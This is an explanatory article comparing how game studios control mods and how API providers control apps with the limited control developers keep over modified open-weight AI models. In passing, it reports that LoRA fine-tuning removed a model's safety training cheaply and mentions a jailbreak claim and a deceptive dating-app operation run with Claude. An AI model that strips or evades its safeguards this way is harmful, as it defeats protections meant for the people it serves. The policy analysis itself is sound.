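# Can the rules for game mods and public APIs govern modified versions of open-weight AI models?

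## What are "tinkering" and a modified open-weight model?

Marketing scholars use "tinkering" to mean an arrangement in which a firm lets customers modify its product within set conditions and decides which modifications enter the official version. The standard example is video games, where players make mods that add maps, characters or rules to a game they already own, and a studio occasionally includes one in a later release. The other usual example is the public API (application programming interface), which lets outside programs send requests to a firm's system under the firm's rules.

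In both cases, outsiders build on a firm's work while the firm keeps much of the control through a permission regime, a mix of contract terms, technical barriers and distribution rules. For a game, the main document is the end-user licence agreement (EULA), the standard contract that software buyers accept. The technical barriers matter as much, because a mod normally doesn't work without a copy of the original game.

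Some AI developers also let strangers build on their work. They publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can download the file, alter it and share the result. Many attach a licence that sets conditions on modified versions, much as a studio sets conditions on mods. Whether such conditions can work for AI models depends on why they work for games and APIs, and on how far those reasons still apply once the weights are public.

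### The four forms of co-creation

The term "tinkering" comes from a typology in Rindfleisch and O'Hern's *Customer Co-Creation* (2010). Marketing thought had traditionally treated product development as a firm's internal business and customers as fairly passive buyers. *Customer Co-Creation* described a shift towards customers who help to make what they buy, an activity it called co-creation. Customers first submit ideas, designs or working changes (contribution), and then somebody picks the few worth keeping (selection). A firm can leave contribution open or set strict requirements for it, and it can make the selection itself or leave that to customers. These two choices give four forms of co-creation.

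| | Customers select | The firm selects |
|---|---|---|
| Open contribution | Collaborating (open-source software) | Tinkering (game mods, public APIs) |
| Fixed contribution | Co-designing (Threadless, a T-shirt seller whose customers choose among submitted designs) | Submitting (design competitions) |

The firm has the least control in collaborating and the most in submitting, with tinkering in between. Tinkering is partly open, because customers may change the product only in certain ways and share what they make only under certain conditions.

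Game mods are a stronger example of tinkering than APIs. In *4 ways to involve your customers in new product development*, the consultant Ramshaw summarised a 2008 version of the typology and illustrated tinkering with computer games alone. Later summaries also attribute the API example to the typology, but it fits less well. A modder alters the game or adds to it, whereas a programmer who uses an API builds a separate program and leaves the firm's system unchanged. APIs still belong in the comparison because they show how much a firm can control when the product never leaves its own computers.

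Open-source software falls under collaborating because its licences let anyone read, change and republish the source code (the text that programmers write), and because the community of users and contributors broadly chooses what goes into the shared version. Most projects have maintainers who accept or reject changes, and some of those maintainers work for a firm. But no single firm controls the selection, because people who dislike the maintainers' choices can take the code and publish a rival version, called a fork.

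An open-weight model doesn't fit neatly into either tinkering or collaborating. Its licence may permit only certain changes, as in tinkering, but anyone who has the file can change any of the weights, so contribution is fully open in practice. Control over selection is also divided. The developer alone decides what goes into its next official model, as a game studio does, but users decide which of the circulating versions to download, and anyone can publish another without the developer's approval. A model with a restrictive licence therefore counts as tinkering under the licence terms but is close to collaborating in practice. Most of the difficulty with licence terms for modified models comes from this difference between what the licence permits and what people can do.

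Modifying an open-weight model is somewhat less collaborative than contributing to an open-source project. Open-source maintainers can read a proposed change to the source code line by line and merge good changes into a shared version. A change to a model may slightly shift billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what the change does by reading them. In practice, nearly every modified model is a fork, and few forks are merged back into the original.

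### What a developer releases

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, describes weights as the numbers that determine how much importance a model gives to each part of its input, and so how it behaves. During training, a computer runs enormous quantities of text or images through the model and adjusts these numbers until the outputs improve. Afterwards the weights are an ordinary file, and anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without asking permission.

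An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whatever the licence terms. People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong because most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). In *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma criticise the division of AI into open and closed as a habit inherited from software. They argue that an AI system has many components, including computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's question) and operational records, and that a developer can open or close each to a different degree. This matters for licensing because a developer who has released the weights may still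 control the data and the running service, but that gives it little control over people who modify the model, since the weights are what they need to do so.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are a convenient example because the company published their sizes and training time. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of 60.8 GiB, and the smaller has 20.9 billion in 12.8 GiB. Either file fits on a cheap portable drive. The larger model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, while the smaller needs as little as 16 GB, which a good home computer has. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip, or almost three months on a thousand such chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, before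 salaries, data and failed attempts. The smaller model took a little over a tenth as many hours.

### Ways of modifying a model

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small set of examples and at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes, or a volunteer might fine-tune one on a language that the developer neglected. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that gains in AI capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including refinement for specific tasks. Outsiders who fine-tune a downloaded model are therefore working at a stage where developers now make much of their own progress.

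Full fine-tuning may adjust every weight, and it yields a complete new file as large as the old one. An adapter is a cheaper route. It is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when a user loads it together with the original. The common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, and its economy is a matter of simple arithmetic. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. Instead of retraining a matrix W, the modifier leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with

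W′ = W + BA.

Suppose W has 2,880 rows and 2,880 columns, matching the width of the main data stream inside the gpt-oss models. W then contains about 8.3 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 46,080, or 1/180 as many. The modifier trains and shares only A and B. A user who prefers a single file can do the addition once and save W′, which turns the adapter into a complete model.

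The cost of modifying a model depends on the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early experiment in which Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model, for less than $200 of computing. Safety training is one kind of safeguard, which means any training or filter that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The figure is old, and the model is small compared with today's largest. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise. Even so, people who modify a model start from the finished weights and don't pay for the original training.

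Merging combines the weights of two or more models without any training. The models must have the same internal layout, and they are typically fine-tuned versions of one original model. The simplest method averages each weight with its counterparts in the other models. The result is a complete model derived from several others, and it may be subject to several licences.

Compression makes the file smaller so that the model runs on cheaper machines and more people can run it. Its main form, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. OpenAI did this itself before releasing gpt-oss, cutting most of the weights to 4.25 bits each. At the more usual 16 bits, the larger gpt-oss model would fill about 218 GiB, too much for a single 80 GB processor. Outsiders who compress a model generally want the same behaviour in less space, so compression may be the least creative kind of modification.

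Distillation differs from the other methods because it does not reuse the original model's weights. Instead, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may have a different design, and the developer does not need a copy of the teacher's weights, because outputs collected through an API are enough. In the strict sense, a "modified model" is made from another model's weights by fine-tuning, adding an adapter, merging or compression. A distilled model falls outside that definition, though a licensor may try to cover it in the licence.

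| Technique | What its maker shares | Does it need the original to run? |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | A complete model | No |
| Adapter | A small file of extra weights | Yes, until somebody adds it into the original |
| Merging | A complete model | No |
| Compression | A complete, smaller model | No |
| Distillation | A complete, separate model | No |

Only the adapter is built like a game mod, as an addition that is useless on its own. The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because the studio sells the game that a mod needs, while the developer has already given everyone the file that an adapter needs.

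Licences often call a modified model a "derivative", a word borrowed from copyright law. Licences that try to govern derivatives rely mainly on two kinds of term. A use restriction forbids certain purposes, such as weapons development or fraud. A pass-down clause requires anyone who shares a modified model to impose the same terms on the next user, so that they also apply to later modifications. Much of this sharing happens on model hubs, websites such as Hugging Face and Civitai where people upload and download models. Each hub has its own rules, which the original model's developer usually does not write.

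### Five controls

Rindfleisch and O'Hern wrote about how firms develop products, and the risks discussed in this literature are commercial. Ramshaw mentions that a firm may end up competing with its customers' modifications. *How firms organize the production of user modifications*, an article on the computer games industry, treats modders as unpaid "complementors" to a manufacturer's platform and explains how the manufacturer can profit from them. This literature hardly discusses harm to third parties. Keeping a modified AI model from being dangerous is a more demanding use of the arrangement than a game studio normally makes of it. If the arrangement failed at that, the failure would not undermine Rindfleisch and O'Hern's typology as an account of product development.

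Developer control also has drawbacks. Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.AI, a company that releases open models, list what users gain without it. They can keep sensitive data on their own premises, run a model without an internet connection, adapt it to languages that large developers ignore, and inspect it for flaws. Permission rules as strict as an API's would remove some of these benefits along with the risks.

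The typology's two axes are too coarse for comparing a EULA with a model licence, so the comparison needs five controls. Scope is what outsiders may change, and distribution is who may share the result. Both come from the idea of tinkering, which includes limits on how customers may modify a product and share what they make. Selection is what becomes official, and it is the typology's second axis. The typology omits the other two controls, dependence and withdrawal, probably because a firm that sells games or runs an API can almost take them for granted. Dependence is whether the result still needs the firm's product or servers. Withdrawal is whether the firm can end permission in practice, not just whether the terms include a termination clause.

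With gpt-oss, OpenAI has some of the five but not others. It set some conditions by releasing the models under a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, with a usage policy. But it has no technical means of limiting scope, since the file contains every weight, or distribution, since files copy perfectly. The models run without OpenAI's servers. On withdrawal, OpenAI acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune the released models to get round their refusals, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access. It keeps full control only over selection, because it decides what the next official gpt-oss will be.

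This follows from open-weight release itself and would hold for any developer. Tse and colleagues call such release one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The developer gives up the ability to control access, monitor use or roll back a version, and a correction reaches only downstream users who choose to install it.

The controls also rely on one another. A firm that can cut off access can easily enforce its rules on scope and distribution, and it seldom needs to go to court. When a modification depends on a firm's product, the firm has this power only while it also controls the supply of that product. An adapter for gpt-oss cannot run without gpt-oss, but this gives OpenAI no power over the adapter's users, because they already have a copy of the model.

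## How do game companies control mods?

A game company's control over mods starts with the sale of the game, because a mod file normally contains only the modder's changes and relies on the player's copy of the game for everything else. Companies write this dependence into their terms. The EULAs for Half-Life, Unreal Tournament and many other games have let modders distribute their mods free to people with a licensed copy, but have not let them distribute the game engine, the program that runs both the game and the mod. A popular mod therefore leads more people to buy the game. Players can avoid buying it by using a pirated copy, though usually not for online play.

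Companies that want mods also supply tools for making them. Blizzard shipped its 2002 strategy game Warcraft III with a map editor, and CD Projekt Red offers a kit called REDmod for Cyberpunk 2077. An editor makes some changes easy and leaves others difficult, so it limits what modders are likely to change without anyone having to enforce a rule. Releasing the source code helps modders most. *Are Gaming Companies Maddened by Mods or Embracing Them?*, by the law firm WSGR (2020), recounts that id Software released the code of its shooting game Doom in 1997, under a licence for non-profit use, but withheld the code of the 2016 remake. Withholding code and tools slows modders down but doesn't stop them, because they can work out how a game stores its files, and some write unofficial editors for others to use.

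Companies use written terms to control what their tools cannot, mainly money, content and ownership. CD Projekt Red lets players use REDmod mods only inside Cyberpunk 2077 and only for non-commercial purposes. It claims no ownership of the mods but takes a licence to distribute them to other players. Amazon Games' *Content Usage Policy* (2025) also requires mods to be free and gives the company a licence to them. The makers of inZOI, a life-simulation game, let players share mods on any platform but forbid changes to the game's code. They keep the right to block a mod and end the offender's licence to play.

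Some companies are much more permissive. In 2020 Electronic Arts released source code from an old Command & Conquer game under the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its source code on the same terms. Some AI licences use this kind of pass-down clause. Other game companies are much stricter. WSGR note that Nintendo has a history of sending modders cease-and-desist letters.

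A game company's practical power over mods comes from the services around the game, because with only its terms it would have to sue hobbyists one at a time. Many PC games are distributed through Steam, a store owned by the game company Valve, and a developer can turn on Steam Workshop, a section where players upload and install mods for that game. The developer can also suspend the account that a player needs for online play. Updates give it further control, because a new version of a game often breaks mods until their makers revise them, and online play normally requires the latest version. But somebody who plays alone, offline, on an old version needs none of these services.

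### What the written policies allow

The best evidence on the terms themselves is *Merit and monetisation* (Thomas, 2023), a study of 30 popular games from 30 publishers. Thomas chose the games from two websites, one that ranks games by popularity and another by prize money in professional competitions. On 21 December 2021, she saved all 61 documents that told players what they could make from these games. She then coded each game's rules for eight activities as permitted, permitted with conditions or not permitted. The results for six of the activities were as follows.

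| Activity | Permitted | With conditions | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making videos of the game | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| Earning money from those videos | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Fan works (art, fiction, fan games) | 5 | 11 | 14 |
| Mods | 2 | 3 | 25 |
| Merchandise | 2 | 2 | 26 |
| Commercial use | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Nineteen of the 30 publishers let players earn money from videos, generally only through advertising, fan donations or a platform's partner programme. Publishers that set conditions almost always forbade charging for access. A few also let fans accept paid commissions for art. Every publisher banned commercial use, meaning use by a business or in competition with the game. Four nevertheless let players make and sell merchandise, sometimes within exact limits. Mojang, the maker of Minecraft, capped a fan's earnings at $5,000 a year and output at 20 of any one item.

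Surprisingly, 25 of 30 publishers prohibited mods, which Thomas points out the industry widely tolerates. She suggests that publishers prefer to reserve their rights and make a separate deal if a mod turns out to be valuable. WSGR, writing from the companies' side, describe this as selective enforcement, in which a studio ignores most modders and pursues the few who help players cheat or who put unsuitable content into a game for children. The sample probably overstates how hostile the industry is to mods, because about half the games came from the competition rankings, and mods can ruin a competitive game. Thomas also studied documents, not enforcement. Even so, a ban in a EULA is weak evidence that a company controls, or even wants to control, what modders do.

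### Why a company might open its game to mods

Tang and Makadok (2025), in *Do user innovation and producer innovation act as complements or as substitutes*, examined what companies gain. They collected data on 62,083 games released on Steam between March 2015, by which time Workshop was available to all developers, and December 2023. For each game, they recorded whether the developer had enabled Workshop and whether it sold downloadable content (DLC), which means official add-ons such as new stories or equipment. Only 2.5% of the games had Workshop and 8.1% had DLC.

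Games with neither Workshop nor DLC sold about 16,600 copies on average, games with Workshop alone 87,300, games with DLC alone 173,900, and games with both 576,700. Among games without DLC, those with Workshop sold about 71,000 more copies than those without it. Among games with DLC, the difference was about 403,000. Tang and Makadok conclude that the two policies reinforce each other. However, these are simple averages, and a developer whose game is already selling well has more reason to offer both.

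Their second analysis followed 338 games that had both kinds of add-on, quarter by quarter, and found that official add-ons tended to displace user-made ones. In one version of the model, a 1% increase in a game's DLC goes with a change in user-made items, one quarter later, of roughly

−0.869 + 0.172 × ln(U) per cent,

where U is the number of user-made items that already exist and ln is the natural logarithm. (The full model also adjusts slightly for the game's age.) For a game with 10 such items, 10% more DLC goes with nearly 5% fewer user-made items than otherwise expected. The effect disappears at about 156 items in this version and at about 400 in another. User-made items had no clear effect on how much DLC the company later released. Tang and Makadok call these results preliminary, and their two models of why developers adopt each policy partly contradict each other.

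If the displacement is real, a company has a commercial interest in how much freedom it gives modders. It can adjust this through Workshop by running either a curated version, where the company or the players approve submissions, or an open one, where every upload is available immediately. In an open Workshop, the company doesn't choose which mods circulate, but it still chooses what goes into the game itself.

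### Counter-Strike and Dota

In 1999, two modders released Counter-Strike, a team shooting game, as a free mod for Valve's 1998 game Half-Life. Players needed Half-Life to run it, so Valve profited from the mod before owning any part of it. Within a year, according to WSGR, Valve had contacted the modders and brought in a studio, Barking Dog. Valve acquired the mod by offering the modders a deal, so it didn't need a contract term that made their work its property. It then sold Counter-Strike as its own product, and by 2008 versions of the game had sold more than 10 million copies.

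Blizzard missed a similar opportunity. In 2003 modders used Warcraft III's map editor to make Defense of the Ancients, or Dota, in which two teams of players fight to destroy each other's base. Like Counter-Strike, Dota was free, needed a copy of the original game and became more popular than that game. Valve, rather than Blizzard, paid a Dota modder for the rights and built Dota 2, a separate game that doesn't need Warcraft III. Blizzard and Valve disputed the ownership for years, and Valve kept the name after a 2012 lawsuit, according to a Kotaku article on Blizzard's later terms. Another company, Riot Games, built League of Legends on the same idea. Although the mod file needed Warcraft III, other companies could use the design and work with people who understood it without Blizzard's game.

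In January 2020 Blizzard released a remake, Warcraft III: Reforged, with a new policy on custom games, its name for mods made with the game's editor. The policy's central term, quoted in GamesIndustry.biz's *Warcraft 3 Reforged EULA gives Blizzard total ownership of all custom games*, was that custom games "are and shall remain the sole and exclusive property of Blizzard". Creators who could not legally give the rights away instead granted Blizzard an exclusive, permanent and irrevocable licence, according to Alissa McAloon of the trade site Game Developer. Creators could accept money to fund their work but could not profit from it without Blizzard's consent, PCGamesInsider.biz's *Warcraft 3* reported. They also had to guarantee that they had not used anyone else's intellectual property.

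Blizzard added this clause 17 years after Dota, the mod that prompted it. In theory, it closes the gap that let Dota leave Blizzard's control. *End of the mods?* (2020), a commentary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, observes that the clause may not affect most Warcraft modders, who work for fun. It does affect those who might make the next Dota, but they can take their ideas to a company with better terms, such as CD Projekt Red. The clause also might not stop a rival from writing a new game with similar rules, which is how Blizzard lost most of the business that Dota created.

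### Paid mods for Skyrim

On 23 April 2015, Valve and Bethesda, the maker of the role-playing game Skyrim, began to let modders charge for Skyrim mods on Steam Workshop. The modder received 25% of the price and the two companies kept the rest. Players objected to paying for things that had been free, and some modders found that other people's paid mods relied on their unpaid work. The companies withdrew the scheme after four days and refunded the buyers.

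Bethesda tried again in 2017 with Creation Club, a store for Skyrim and Fallout 4. This time it chose the projects itself and paid the modders for them. In December 2023 it replaced the store with Creations, where approved modders can sell their work alongside free mods. Thomas counts Creation Club among the attempts that failed because they charged for mods, but that seems too harsh, since Bethesda went on to expand the store. Through these later schemes, Bethesda controlled which mods it endorsed and who could earn money through its store, but not modding in general, since players could still download free mods from independent sites such as Nexus Mods.

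### Rockstar, OpenIV and FiveM

Rockstar Games, the studio behind Grand Theft Auto (GTA), and its parent company, Take-Two, have tried both legal threats and acquisition to control mods. In June 2017, Take-Two sent a cease-and-desist letter to the developers of OpenIV, an unofficial editor that most GTA V mods relied on, alleging that the tool defeated the game's security features. Players responded with many negative reviews on Steam. According to *Modding for Online*, a history by the fan site Rockstar Files, Rockstar then said that the action was not aimed at single-player mods and that Take-Two would not pursue such mods on PC. Another fan site, GTA BOOM, reports that the reversal came within days of the letter.

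Rockstar Games' *PC Single-Player Mods* (2025), a policy dated 6 January 2025, keeps the promise. It says Take-Two "generally will not take legal action" against single-player, non-commercial projects that respect other people's intellectual property. The promise excludes anything that could affect online play, material from other games (including Rockstar's own), and new games, stories, missions or maps. Rockstar adds that the statement is not a licence and that Take-Two may revoke it at any time, so single-player mods are only tolerated. If Take-Two did revoke it, the company would risk another revolt, and mods that people had already downloaded would still work.

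Take-Two has been less tolerant of mods that affect online play or its own sales. WSGR lists two copyright suits from 2019. The first was against the makers of Evolve, a cheat menu that gave players godlike powers over others in GTA's online mode. The second was against a project that would have let people play Red Dead Redemption on PC, where Take-Two had not yet released it.

FiveM lets players run their own multiplayer servers for GTA V, many of them for role-play, and a sister platform, RedM, does the same for Red Dead Redemption 2. Take-Two sent FiveM's developers a cease-and-desist letter in 2015, according to GTA BOOM. GamesRadar+'s *Rockstar joins forces with one of the biggest names in GTA RP* reported that Rockstar bought the team, Cfx.re, on 11 August 2023. Enforcement became stricter within about two months. Cfx.re told server operators to remove all real-world cars and, in a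 warning quoted by GamesRadar+, said that taking off the badges was not enough.

The platform's current licence took effect on 12 January 2026. *FiveM Server Monetisation*, from the hosting company GameServerKings, reproduces the licence's main terms. Operators receive a limited, revocable licence that they cannot transfer. They may take payments only through the company Tebex. They may not sell in-game currency for real money, offer chance-based loot boxes, run a server on behalf of a brand or promote cryptocurrency. Rockstar can add to these prohibitions at any time.

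These rules are backed by technical controls, which a EULA for an offline game lacks. A FiveM server starts only with a key tied to the operator's account, so the server stops when Rockstar suspends the account. Modders who sell scripts can lock them with an escrow system, and a locked script will not start on a server whose operator has no right to it. A rented script stops working when the subscription ends, but a one-off purchase from Rockstar's marketplace brings an irrevocable licence. Operators also have to keep their server software updated, because players cannot join a server from the official list once its software is unsupported and more than three months old. Rockstar, for its part, has to maintain the platform. When it upgraded GTA V on PC, it kept the old version running partly so that FiveM would continue to work, according to a notice quoted on TechPowerUp.

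The marketplace opened on the same day as the new licence. Gamepressure's *They used to ban them, now they make money on them* counted 323 items there, 17 of them free. Mein-MMO raises the possibility that Rockstar had taken down several independent mods to make way for the marketplace.

Rockstar published further guidelines on 10 September 2026, which seem to be meant mainly for FiveM and RedM creators, according to *Rockstar zaostrza zasady dla moderów* (Berlik, 2026). They forbid modders to extend or alter official stories, missions and characters, to mix worlds from different Rockstar games or to depict real people, and they make Rockstar's own platforms the only licensed places to earn money from mods. Much of this isn't new, although *Rockstar officially draws a hard line on GTA mods ahead of GTA 6* (Connor, 2026) presents it as a stricter approach. The January 2025 policy already excluded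 new stories and mixed worlds, and the January 2026 licence already restricted payment on FiveM. The rules are also no easier to enforce for offline play than before, and according to the headline of GamesRadar+'s *Modding GTA 6 sounds illegal in Rockstar's guidelines*, such rules have never stopped modders.

### Unpaid work and backlash

Critics object that companies profit from work they don't pay for. In 2005 the media scholar Julian Kücklich coined the word "playbour" for activity that feels like play to modders but creates value for someone else's business. Modding keeps old games selling, shows which ideas are popular and trains future employees, at no cost to the studio. WSGR, which advises game companies, describes a similar effect as an advantage, saying that Creation Club lets Bethesda get programmers to fix and improve its games without employing them.

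Companies usually reply that modders are volunteers who enjoy the work, and that the studio contributes the game, the tools and most of the audience. They can also point to the stores that now pay some modders. This is a fair answer when a company lets modders own their work, but a much weaker one for Blizzard's 2020 terms, under which modders gave up all rights to their mods without payment, however successful the mods became.

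Heavy-handed control can also drive modders and players away. The Skyrim and OpenIV protests are the clearest evidence, since large companies backed down within days in both cases. *To mod or not to mod* examines why people stop contributing to the modding communities of five best-selling games. The statistical analysis showed that modders made fewer new mods as the quality of existing ones rose. Modders' online discussions showed that people gave up when they felt exploited or unsupported, or saw others appropriate their work. Much of this bad behaviour came from other modders, so the study only partly supports blaming companies.

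Backlash doesn't always work, either. Rockstar has kept tightening the rules for FiveM since 2023, probably because FiveM's operators need Rockstar's platform every day and have few alternatives, whereas the OpenIV letter threatened something millions of people already had on their own computers.

### Which controls worked

| Control | Where it worked | Where it existed mainly on paper |
|---|---|---|
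| Scope | Official editors; content rules on FiveM servers | Bans on new stories or altered files in offline play |
| Dependence | Mods that need a bought game; servers that need a key | The idea behind a mod, as with Dota |
| Distribution | Steam Workshop and company-run stores | Independent mod sites |
| Withdrawal | Online accounts, server keys, rented scripts | Offline mods that players have already downloaded |
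| Selection | Hiring modders or buying their work | Blizzard's claim to own every custom game |

Companies had firm control over mods when modders or players continued to need something from them, such as an account, a server key or a place in a store. Selling a copy of the game gave them less control, because after the sale they could do little about what the owner did offline. Companies that paid modders could usually get the mods they wanted, but this did not remove the mods they rejected.

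Most studios can accept this because an unauthorised offline mod usually costs them little. They concentrate on cheating and rival products, which threaten their revenue. Offline modding is the part of modding most like modifying an open-weight model, because people hold a complete copy and can change it in private. Even Take-Two eventually offered to tolerate offline mods, within limits it can seldom enforce.

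## How do public-API rules control what outsiders build?

People who build on a public API never get a copy of the product, unlike players who buy a game. Their program sends a request over the internet, and the firm's servers do the work and send back only the answer. Even if millions of people have installed the program, it does little without those answers. The API provider can therefore decide whether to allow each request as it arrives, whereas a studio gives permission once, when it sells the game.

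### How a firm controls access

A developer usually has to register with the firm that runs an API before using it, giving at least a name and an email address and often a description of the planned app. The firm then issues a key, a long secret code that the developer's program attaches to every request. If the program handles other people's accounts, as an alternative Twitter app does, each of those people must also approve the program. The firm then gives the program a token, a second code that allows access only to the kinds of data the person agreed to share.

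When a request arrives, the firm's server checks that the key belongs to an active account and that the account may use the requested function. It also checks that the account is within its rate limit, which is the number of requests it may make in a given period. The server does the work and returns an answer only if the request passes these checks. Most firms also log the account, time and type of each request so they can send bills and search for abuse later.

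Firms often add app review for sensitive functions, in which staff look at what an app does and why it needs the data before they enable access. Review happens mainly at the start, so a developer can behave well during it and change the app afterwards. After review, the firm relies on its logs.

The firm withdraws permission by marking the key as invalid, and every copy of the app stops working at its next request. The firm doesn't need a court order, the developer's cooperation or a good reason. It has almost as much control over what apps can do with the API, because a program can't use a function that the servers don't offer. Registration is the weakest point, since the firm often knows only what applicants choose to tell it.

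### How Twitter and Reddit shut out other apps

Twitter and Reddit adopted outsiders' work much as Valve adopted Counter-Strike. Twitter bought Tweetie, an independent iPhone app, in 2010 and turned it into its official app, and Reddit did the same with Alien Blue in 2014. Other developers kept making rival apps, which many heavy users preferred, but in 2023 both companies got rid of most of these apps.

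Users of Twitter apps such as Tweetbot and Twitterrific began to report outages on 12 January 2023. Gizmodo explained that these apps can't operate without the API, so their developers could do nothing. Five days later Twitter announced that it was enforcing "long-standing API rules", but it didn't name them. It didn't write down a rule against the apps until 19 January, a week after it cut them off. The new clause in its developer agreement forbade outsiders to create "a substitute or similar service or product" to its own apps, according to 9to5Google's *Twitter officially bans third-party clients in new developer agreement* (2023). Engadget's *Twitter’s new developer terms ban third-party clients* called this the only substantive change to the 5,000-word agreement.

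Reddit used a price instead. In April 2023 it announced that it would charge heavy users of its API, and the price turned out to be $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Christian Selig, who made the popular iPhone app Apollo, said that it sent about 7 billion requests a month. Apollo would have owed Reddit

7,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.24 = $1.68 million a month,

or about $20 million a year. It couldn't fit within the free allowance of 100 requests a minute either, because it averaged about 162,000. Selig closed Apollo on 30 June, the day before the charges began, and several other apps closed too. Moderators had shut thousands of Reddit's communities that month in protest. Reddit exempted some non-commercial accessibility apps but kept its price, so the protest achieved much less than the ones over Skyrim and OpenIV.

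Both companies had commercial reasons. Running an API costs money, and people who read posts in another company's app may never see the adverts that pay for the service. Reddit also objected to AI companies collecting its users' conversations without paying. But developers had built businesses on access that the companies could withdraw within days or weeks, and they had no way to appeal.

Firms can also use this power against competitors. In January 2013 Facebook stopped Vine, a video app that Twitter had just launched, from helping its users find their Facebook friends. Internal emails that a UK parliamentary committee published in 2018 show that Mark Zuckerberg approved the decision. Courts don't always enforce platform terms. In 2024, for example, a US judge dismissed claims by X (formerly Twitter) against a company that collected public posts. But a platform can cut off an app without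 going to court, as Twitter did with Tweetbot.

### The June 2026 shutdown of two AI models

AI companies that keep their weights private also sell access through APIs. They can shut off that access, and in June 2026 a US government order led one of them to do so. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer.

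The government's letter gave no details of its national security concern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process set by statute.

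In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

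The episode is probably the clearest example of withdrawal in practice, because one company disabled a product used worldwide within hours. It also shows how crude withdrawal can be, since Anthropic didn't know which users were foreigners and could only comply by turning the models off for everyone. An open-weight developer could not have done even that, because developers lose control once they publish the weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

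### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Revoking a key stops future requests but does not delete the answers a developer has already saved. Facebook learned this from thisisyourdigitallife, a personality quiz app by Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge.

When Kogan built his quiz app, Facebook's API let developers collect information about the people who installed an app and also about their friends, unless the friends had changed their privacy settings. About 270,000 people installed the app. Facebook later estimated that Kogan might have obtained data on as many as 87 million people, nearly all of whom had never used the app or agreed to share anything with it. The data included their public profiles, birthdays, home cities and the pages they had liked.

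Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook had already announced in April 2014 that apps would lose most access to friends' data and that its staff would review apps that wanted sensitive information, but it had given existing apps a year to adapt.

In December 2015, after *The Guardian* reported what had happened, Facebook banned the quiz and demanded that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica delete the data. Both certified that they had. Facebook couldn't verify this because the files were on other people's computers. In March 2018, newspapers reported that copies still existed. Facebook then hired a forensics firm to inspect Cambridge Analytica's systems, but the firm stopped when the UK's data regulator asked it to make way for an official investigation.

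In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order, partly because of how it had shared data about users' friends. Because the regulator punished the platform for lax control, rather than the recipient of the data, other API providers had a strong reason to be stricter. The fine could not bring back the data, though. Facebook lost technical control when the data left its servers, and after that it could rely only on a contract and a signed promise, much like the developer of an open-weight model.

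### Usage policies for AI models

AI companies' APIs use the same keys, limits and logs, but providers find it harder to judge what customers build because a request to a language model can be about anything, unlike a request for a Facebook friend list. Providers therefore publish usage policies that forbid purposes such as fraud or weapons development, and they run classifiers (automated filters) on what customers send and what the model returns. They also keep records. For example, Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it retain their data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this had a downside for its business.

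Even full access to the conversations may not reveal what an app is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 users, while the studio advertised the service as entirely human. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation exposed the deception. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts, which cut off the apps' access to Claude, but the studio also used models from other providers and could look for a replacement.

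### Hosted fine-tuning

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without receiving it. OpenAI opened such a service for its GPT-3.5 Turbo model in August 2023. The customer uploads a file of sample requests and the answers the model should give. The provider screens the file for forbidden material, trains the model on its own computers and stores the new version there. The customer gets only a model name to use in API requests, and the provider's policies and filters still apply to each request.

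This fits the definition of tinkering better than an ordinary API or an open-weight release does, because the customer changes the product and the provider can limit the changes. Customers cannot merge the modified model with another, compress it or share the file. They also lose it if the provider closes their account, and usually if the provider retires the original model.

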